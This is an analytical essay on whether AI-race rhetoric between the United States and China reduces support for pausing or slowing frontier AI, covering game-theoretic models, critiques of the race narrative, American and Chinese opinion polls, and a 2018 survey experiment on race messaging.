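# How race rhetoric among democracies affects willingness to pause or slow frontier AI

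## What race rhetoric is and how it bears on slowing down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, the leading ones mostly in the United States and their closest competitors in China. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have asked those companies, and the governments that oversee them, to slow down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually everything) until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said they also favored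 a slower pace.

The usual objection to proposals to slow AI development is that they aren't feasible, because each country gains by carrying on while the others stop (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Most critics don't claim that slowing down would be bad if everyone did it. Race rhetoric is the public version of the feasibility objection, the argument that a country must develop a technology fast because a rival will otherwise get ahead. In American speeches the rival is nearly always China, but the argument also applies between friendly countries.

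Race rhetoric is a stronger objection to some kinds of slowing than to others. A pause stops the training or release of stronger models for a set time or until some condition holds. A slowdown deliberately reduces how fast capabilities grow, without such a stop. Either can be unilateral, meaning that one country or company does it whatever the others do, or coordinated, meaning that several do it together, each on condition that the others do. Race rhetoric is a direct objection to unilateral slowing. It applies to coordinated slowing only if the rival would refuse or cheat, so it matters whether there is verification, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

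Talk of an AI race predates the current boom. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of falling behind in AI back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in the technology by 2030. By 2025 this language had entered official American policy. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples. The White House's AI Action Plan opens with the claim that Americans are racing other countries for "global dominance" in the technology. Vice President Vance has worried that pausing for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Democrats talk this way too. Senator Chuck Schumer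 warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere."

### The argument against slowing, premise by premise

Statements like these run together three claims: that a rival is competing, that being first brings a lasting advantage, and that safety rules would cost the lead. Any of them can be true without the others. Countries compete hard in pharmaceuticals, for instance, and regulators still make drug companies run trials. To get from the three claims to "so we must not slow down" takes a few more steps, which speakers usually leave out. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

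1. A rival is trying to build the same thing and is close enough behind that a delay would matter.
2. Whoever builds it first keeps a large advantage, perhaps permanently.
3. The rival would use that advantage much worse than one's own country would.
4. Slowing down, or adopting safety rules, would cost enough time to change who comes first.
5. The rival would not slow down in return.
6. Losing the race is worse than what could go wrong by running it fast.

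*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American officials think they have a 90% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, and so a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which they count as equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. They decide to build because 10% is the smaller risk. Their choice is reasonable, but it depends entirely on those estimates. If they put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%, or if haste raised their own risk of disaster to 25%, they would wait by the same reasoning. Katzke and Futerman think haste does raise that risk, since competition pushes developers to finish before they have adequate controls.

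Critics have most strongly challenged the premise about lasting advantage. Its strong form is the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katzke and Futerman note that AI would have to do two things to give one country a decisive military advantage. It would have to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, and it would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement.

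Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to stay ahead. Their best example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which the company released in September 2024 while saying little about how it worked. The release showed everyone that the approach could scale, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have lasted decades, which they attribute to the factories, capital and hands-on know-how those technologies need. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

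The exception is AI that improves itself by building its own successor, which could make a lead of a few months grow instead of shrink. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and because electricity and hardware would become the bottleneck. This argument seems to me the weakest part of their case.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and that the early stages of this feedback loop have arguably begun.

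The claim that safety rules would lose a country its lead covers rules with very different effects. A duty to report test results takes up some staff time, while a pause stops training altogether. Graylin denies that rules need to be very burdensome, noting that China regulates its own AI industry heavily and reviews models before their public release. China's example shows that a country can regulate and still keep pace, but not that its rules impose no burden. Graylin also estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. A gap that small hardly looks like a lasting advantage, but a six-month unilateral pause would more than erase it.

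Some people want a lead in AI because they take its dangers seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to spend time on safety, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that allied democracies build up a lead together. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use the lead for safety work. The second objection is strong because every month of safety work shrinks the lead, and people can always cite the race as a reason not to do it.

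### Is China's government racing to general AI?

China is competing in AI. Its companies sell models around the world, and its military has been moving toward what it calls "intelligentized warfare". But the argument against slowing depends on the narrower claim that Beijing is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most mental work as well as capable people) before the United States does.

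There is little public evidence for that. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need to do. Graylin adds that even after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them, which is odd for a government trying to move as fast as possible.

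The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's roadmap toward superintelligence, which is backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Critics of a ban used that roadmap as their main evidence. Transformer responds that Chinese companies invest a fraction of what Western ones do. For example, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

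One reason for caution is that much of the skeptical writing comes from overlapping authors. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who has made the same case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, and Rendall and colleagues cite that paper too. Another reason is that published plans would not reveal a secret program, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". But Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need data centers so large that other countries could easily see them. Most likely, Chinese companies are chasing AGI with less money than American ones, and Beijing has not made it a national project. That could change quickly, since, as Graylin notes, the state can direct these companies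 when it thinks critical interests are at stake.

### Two versions of the same race

But if the rival really is competing, whether slowing makes sense depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing alone. The table shows two versions of a game in which countries A and B each choose to slow or race. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | Both slow | A races, B slows | A slows, B races | Both race |
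| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing alone pays | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Racing is itself dangerous | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is the chance that B slows, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from slowing and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will slow. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

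In the bottom row, slowing gives A 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, so when *p* is above 50%. At 60%, slowing gives 2.8 and racing gives 2.6, while at 40% they give 2.2 and 2.4. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side wants to slow if it expects the other to slow, and to race if it doesn't.

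So the claim that "China will never slow down" matters only in the bottom row's game, where the argument for racing depends entirely on it. In the top row, A should race even if China would slow down.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that countries care more about relative capability than about absolute safety, so that a country that pauses alone loses security. Katzke and Futerman think this leaves out the dangers of winning, namely war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. Slowing is then the better choice if the chance that the other side also slows is more than one in nine, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

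In Roussel and colleagues' model, which of the two games states are playing depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do relative to the value of winning safely. Two states each pause or race, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, once the harm exceeds about 1.6 times the value of the prize, pausing is worthwhile if the other side pauses too. Pausing against a rival that keeps racing is worthwhile only above about 8.9 times. Between those figures, the states face a trust dilemma. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize instead of nothing, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so the results depend heavily on the premise about lasting advantage. The model has only one round, and two of the paper's authors belong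 to the Future of Life Institute, but anyone can put other numbers into it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a game played over time. Two firms choose how fast to go, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, a lasting race is not an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last. Slowing is harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

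Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on their beliefs about these quantities. Race rhetoric could therefore discourage slowing by making the prize look bigger, the danger look smaller, or the other side look certain to race.

### The academic criticism, and the reply

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. In a trust dilemma, two countries that would both rather slow down can end up racing just because each has heard that the other will. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage with approval.

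McInerney (2024) argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an AI arms race revives older Western fears of being overrun by China and presents the United States and China as opposed civilizations, which makes cooperation hard to imagine. If she is right, the rhetoric lowers people's estimate of *p* without giving them any information about what the Chinese government intends.

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications up to 2024 and finds three main criticisms of the narrative: it exaggerates Chinese capabilities, it serves technology companies and defense contractors, and it does harm, for example to research collaboration and to countries that do not want to pick a side. The criticism about capabilities is much weaker now, because it rests on figures such as 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, and the gap has since shrunk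 a lot. The doubts about China's aims do not depend on those counts.

People argue that race rhetoric produces a race more often than they offer evidence for it. Transformer reports one telling anecdote. When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

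The counterargument is that the rivalry is real, regardless of the rhetoric. He and Heeks set out the security case fairly. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and both governments are spending heavily on military AI. Michael Horowitz, whom they cite, compares a complacent United States to the Royal Navy when aircraft carriers arrived. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that governments are most likely to miscalculate during the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so getting through it faster could help stability.

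The reply refutes the claim that there is no competition, but it gives less support to the argument against slowing down. A real military rivalry is a reason to want a good army and secure computers, but it doesn't settle whether the rival would match a slowdown or how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

### Two routes from words to policy

Race rhetoric could hold back a slowdown through voters. If politicians or advertisers convince the public that slowing down means losing to China, support for slowing could fall, and elected officials could follow their voters. The rhetoric could also persuade ministers, legislators or their advisers directly, whatever the public thinks. Companies have tried both, with television advertisements for voters and private pitches to officials.

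If race rhetoric works through voters, polls should move when the message spreads, and people who read a race message in an experiment should become less willing to slow AI development than people who did not. If it works through officials, a government can refuse to slow while most of the public still wants it to, and polls will be of very little use for predicting policy. The remedies also differ, because changing voters' minds about China would not sway a minister who was already ignoring public opinion.

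The rhetoric may instead change nobody's mind and just give officials a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. According to Transformer, the Biden administration used the race with China to justify cutting off China's access to advanced chips. Under President Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks used the same race to argue that Chinese AI should run on American chips. The race argument can't have produced both policies by itself.

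## What Americans say when safety is set against the lead over China

If race rhetoric works by persuading voters, its effect should show up in American polls. Some polls ask how important a single goal is, such as leading the world in AI, while others make people choose between two goals, such as safety rules and a lead over China. Most Americans say they want the lead, but when they have to choose, they usually pick safety by a wide margin. The share who pick safety ranges from 50% to 80% and depends a lot on the wording.

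### How much people want to lead

Americans broadly support leading the world in AI, but much of that support is mild. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, asking how important it is for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". In Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% call this extremely or very important, and 22% call it not too important or not at all important. The largest single group, 34%, chose "somewhat important", according to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

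RAND, a nonprofit policy research institute, drew a more enthusiastic conclusion from a survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that on a scale from 0 to 10, 37% rated the importance of American leadership a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND's answer to whether the public sees AI as a competition the country must win is "a resounding yes". That seems too strong, because nobody had to rank leadership against anything else and a 6 out of 10 roughly means "somewhat important". In Pew's survey, 77% called leadership at least somewhat important, so the two results are probably about the same.

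After controlling for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI applications were more likely to think American leadership vital, but no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want the lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that their worry about China comes from a general view of China, not from fears about AI. These are only correlations, and people who already like AI may both use it more and want their country to be good at it. But if RAND is right, many people would want their country to lead even without any talk of a Chinese threat.

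Leading China in AI looks less important when people rate it alongside other goals. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

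In a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, AI guardrails and copyright protection were each more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). AI threatens the jobs of the campaign's members, so they have an interest in that result. AP-NORC has no such interest, and it also found that human control was more popular than leading China. Neither survey shows what people would give up, since a respondent could call every goal important.

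In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% said the United States was more advanced, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Graylin, by contrast, estimates that American frontier models are two or three months ahead. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think that China is ahead (43% against 30%) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% against 54%). So, at least between the parties, believing that China is ahead doesn't go along with wanting to race.

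### Too fast, but not a full stop

*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter were content with the pace and 8% wanted it to be faster. Between the two polls, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea because China might gain an advantage. Neither event seems to have changed opinion much, though the comparison is loose because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it.

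*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that in another September poll, half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast. A new organization launched by Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a top target of the AI industry, commissioned the poll. Its figure is 14 points below AP-NORC's for the same month, so a change of a few points between polls by different organizations means very little.

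People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found nearly three-quarters of adults in favor of slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, but the more important limitation is that respondents could support both.

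*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI. The survey was conducted on June 10–11, 2026, and has a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would effectively be a pause, to having no rules by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for a pause therefore depended on the alternative offered, and supporters and opponents could each accurately cite one of these results.

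### Choosing between safety and the lead

In spring 2025 Gallup asked American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In the same survey 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most people who want the lead must also prefer keeping the rules. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, so the result is hard to attribute to a sponsor that wanted caution.

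The polling company Change Research found a smaller majority with different wording. It asked 2,299 registered voters on March 23–28, 2025 to choose between strict government rules for safe and fair AI, even if that meant slower innovation, and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that meant more risk. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% wanted strict rules and 20% wanted fewer. Here too, a majority (65%) called trying to preserve the lead over China a worthwhile goal.

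A year later, Change Research asked about China directly. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters, surveyed on April 3–7, 2026, preferred stricter rules even if these meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Swartz gives no percentages, and Change Research offers the full data only to people who sign up for its portal, so the size of the majority is unclear. In 2025 a majority of Republicans preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies somewhat less competitive abroad. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans want regulation than oppose it, even if it means potentially losing the lead. Republican support may have fallen below half, but one can't tell whether any drop came from the change in wording or from the passage of a year.

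*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters chose a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the country, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The split was almost the same in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, where the question did not mention China. In that poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favored moving fast, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

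Polls already showed majority support for caution in June 2024, when the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. The question mixed safety with security, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. On a second question, which posed a harder choice, half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

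### What changes the answers

The clearest evidence on how wording affects answers comes from a survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project that warns that limits on American AI could help China become the leader. The survey is undated but mentions a 2022 White House document on AI. The project first asked whether people preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for allowing rapid development rose from 19% to 33%.

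| Survey | Careful option | Fast option | Careful | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Maintain safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, 2025, in Balara | Careful approach, to manage risks to the U.S. | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
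| Axios Harris, 2025, in The Daily Beast | Companies get AI right, even if progress is slower | Companies advance rapidly | 77% | 23% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limit rapid AI development | Allow rapid AI development | 66% | 19% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, even if risks increase | 62% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024, in TIME | Stop any country from building powerful AI | Build fast to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
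| America's New Majority Project, after the China prompt | Limit rapid AI development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

This looks like a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how an issue is presented when the facts stay the same. But the same people answered twice, with no comparison group that skipped the material about China. Some may have changed their answers because they guessed that the pollster wanted them to, and others because they had thought about the matter for longer. Separating these causes would take an experiment that assigns messages at random. The shift is large, and the project had a strong incentive to present the Chinese threat forcefully. Even so, supporters of limits outnumbered supporters of speed by 17 points.

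Mentioning China is not enough to produce such a shift. Voters in the Fox News poll heard about China only as a reason for one of two options, and few chose that option. The New Majority survey made respondents think about a Chinese lead in AI and also asked whether it was a greater risk to safety than rapid development at home, and 43% agreed that it was. A politician making the race argument is doing something more like the New Majority survey, so the Fox News result probably makes the public look harder to persuade than it is.

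Support for caution also depends on what people take it to mean. Gallup and Change Research asked within about two months of each other, and support for the careful option differed by 18 points. Gallup's wording was about maintaining rules, which makes caution sound like leaving things as they are, while Change Research's was about strict rules. Wording may not account for the whole difference, because Gallup sampled all adults and Change Research only registered voters. Support for the careful option also differed by 25 points between the two AI Policy Institute questions, which were part of a single 2024 poll. The careful option changed from restricting dangerous releases to preventing every country from building powerful AI, which is much more ambitious.

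Sponsors seem to affect the results less than one might expect. The largest majorities for caution in the table came from Fox News and from Gallup's partnership with a competitiveness think tank, while one of the smallest came from the AI Policy Institute, which wants caution. A sponsor can still get the headline it wants by choosing which questions to ask and which to publicize. The larger limitation is that the China questions from Change Research, Fox News and America's New Majority Project were about rules, limits or a careful approach, not a pause. Voters who would accept a testing requirement even if it put the lead at some risk might not accept a six-month pause that would more than erase the lead.

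### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats disagree most about how much the lead matters and how alarming AI is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, though a majority of Republicans said it had.

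| Answer | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center | 54% | 34% |
| Preserving the lead over China is worthwhile | Change Research | 80% | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 54% | 76% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 53% | 77% |
| Maintain safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | 79% | 88% |
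| Limit rapid AI development, before the China prompt | America's New Majority Project | 66% | 64% |

The partisan gaps shrink to nine points or fewer when people choose between rules and speed. The more likely explanation is that Republicans want to beat China more than Democrats do but still want companies to follow safety rules. That would fit the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 results, which showed gaps of only two to six points on the main safety questions. The widest partisan gap in that study was on export controls for AI hardware and software, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favored. Timing is a less likely explanation. The Gallup survey is from 2025, and Republicans may have grown less cautious as President Trump argued against slowing, but the gaps on safety were still small in June 2026.

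The results for age are harder to interpret because surveys disagree about which age group worries more about AI. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, against 26% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found that older voters were also much more concerned than excited about AI, with concern rising from 41% among those under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. AP-NORC found the opposite pattern on pace, with people under 30 more worried than those 60 and over. If the AI Policy Institute is right, the people who most value American leadership are also the most worried about AI, and race messages would set those two concerns against each other.

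### Are these answers cheap?

Poll respondents give up nothing when they choose safety over the lead. The trade-off questions don't spell out what falling behind China would mean for wages or security, and people might answer differently if they had to live with the consequences. AI also ranks low among voters' concerns. In the poll for Bores's organization, voters put it last on a list of 13 issues, a result that is more credible because it is awkward for the sponsor.

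Some evidence points the other way. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of the 1,002 registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports in its headline that 71% of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Those answers also don't show how people will vote, since someone can prefer a strict candidate on AI and then vote on the cost of living. Better evidence comes from Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), which checked 2,840 people against voter files and found voters more in favor of regulation than non-voters, so the majorities don't come mainly from people who don't vote.

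The objection also applies to support for the race, since respondents give up nothing by rating American leadership 10 out of 10. RAND also notes some behavior that doesn't match the stated worry about China. DeepSeek's AI chat program became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. If neither kind of answer requires people to give anything up, the exact percentages deserve little trust, but there's no particular reason to think this inflates support for safety more than support for speed.

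AI is a low priority for voters, and people who rarely think about an issue tend to have weak opinions about it. A well-funded campaign about China could therefore probably change some voters' minds, as the New Majority survey suggests. Low priority also means a legislator who votes against safety rules that most voters support runs little risk of losing a seat over it.

### The students at Tsinghua and Peking University

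There is much less polling in China. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two leading universities, whose graduates often go on to positions of influence. Asked whether they would support a worldwide pause of six months or more in developing large-scale AI, 35% agreed, 43% disagreed, and 21% were neutral or uncertain. For comparison, the paper cites 2023 polls of Americans in which YouGov found 58–61% in favor, depending on the framing, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%.

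The students' reluctance seems to come from optimism about AI. Four in five agreed that it would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten humanity's existence. The survey had no question on whether they feared falling behind the United States, so it can't show whether race rhetoric influences them. Still, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. And 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed.

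Corvino and Li caution against generalizing from these results. Two elite universities in Beijing don't represent China. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, which may have made some of them cautious in an authoritarian state. Their support for regulation and cooperation matches the government's position, so those two answers are the least reliable. Their answer on a pause is less open to this doubt, and it fits a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, in which 27% of Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

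In the New Majority survey, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. In a trust dilemma, people who expect the other side to cheat should want to race. Yet 66% of the same sample had initially favored limits on American development, so at least 40% both wanted limits and distrusted China. After the China prompt, at least 24% still held both views. Some of these people may think rapid AI development is dangerous enough for the United States to limit it alone, and others may not have considered the two answers together. The project asked only about trust, not about an agreement that inspectors could check.

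## Experiments that test whether race messages change minds

A poll can show that people who hear race rhetoric tend to agree with it, but not that the rhetoric persuaded them. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call American leadership in AI important, a difference Pew Research Center reports alongside President Trump's declaration that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Republican voters may have taken their view from Trump, he may be repeating what they already thought, or they may all share an older distrust of China. The poll results would be the same in each case. RAND saw "strong alignment" between public attitudes and the AI Action Plan, but it surveyed people in spring 2025, before the White House released the plan in July, so the plan can't have caused the answers, though earlier speeches could have.

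A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to groups that read different texts. Each group has about the same mix of parties, ages and prior opinions of China, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference. The survey by America's New Majority Project, in which support for limits on AI fell after people considered the Chinese threat, had only one group.

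### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

The most direct test of race messages about AI is now eight years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 American adults from June 6 to 14, 2018, for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the one that works.

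Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three continuations:

- **Stay ahead** (505 people): some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more so that American AI stays ahead of China's. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
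- **War risk** (493 people): a race could push both countries to deploy military AI that they don't understand or can't control, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity** (492 people): the same paragraph about accidents, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and his hope that researchers can create AI "for the good of the world".

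Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsens the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this means giving up some American advantages. The table gives the share who agreed or disagreed and the average score, with "don't know" answers counted as the overall average, as Zhang and Dafoe did.

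| Article | Invest: agree / disagree | Invest: average | Cooperate: agree / disagree | Cooperate: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 49% / 14% | 0.61 | 49% / 16% | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 48% / 17% | 0.54 | 46% / 19% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 46% / 20% | 0.45 | 50% / 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% / 13% | 0.60 | 51% / 15% | 0.60 |

The "stay ahead" article is the closest to race rhetoric, and it had very little effect. People who read it were slightly less supportive of military investment, which the article argued for, and slightly less supportive of cooperation. Both differences could easily be due to chance, which can produce gaps of up to roughly 0.15 points with about 500 people in each group. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on cooperation, but it makes a large increase in support for military investment unlikely.

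Only the war-risk article had a statistically significant effect. The share of people who agreed with military investment fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. Zhang and Dafoe write that the article decreased agreement by 27%. That figure matches the relative drop in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45, and doesn't mean that a quarter of supporters changed their minds. It is large mostly because the scale has zero in the middle. If Zhang and Dafoe had coded the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. The phrase "slightly decreases" in their own summary describes the effect better.

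I put little weight on even that effect. Comparing three articles with the control group on two statements makes six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison passed the usual 5% test would still be up to about one in four. The common-humanity article also contained the same paragraph about accidents and nuclear escalation, but it did not change support for military investment. Either Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning, or Musk's quotation alone produced the effect, or the war-risk result was partly luck.

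### Wanting to compete and to cooperate

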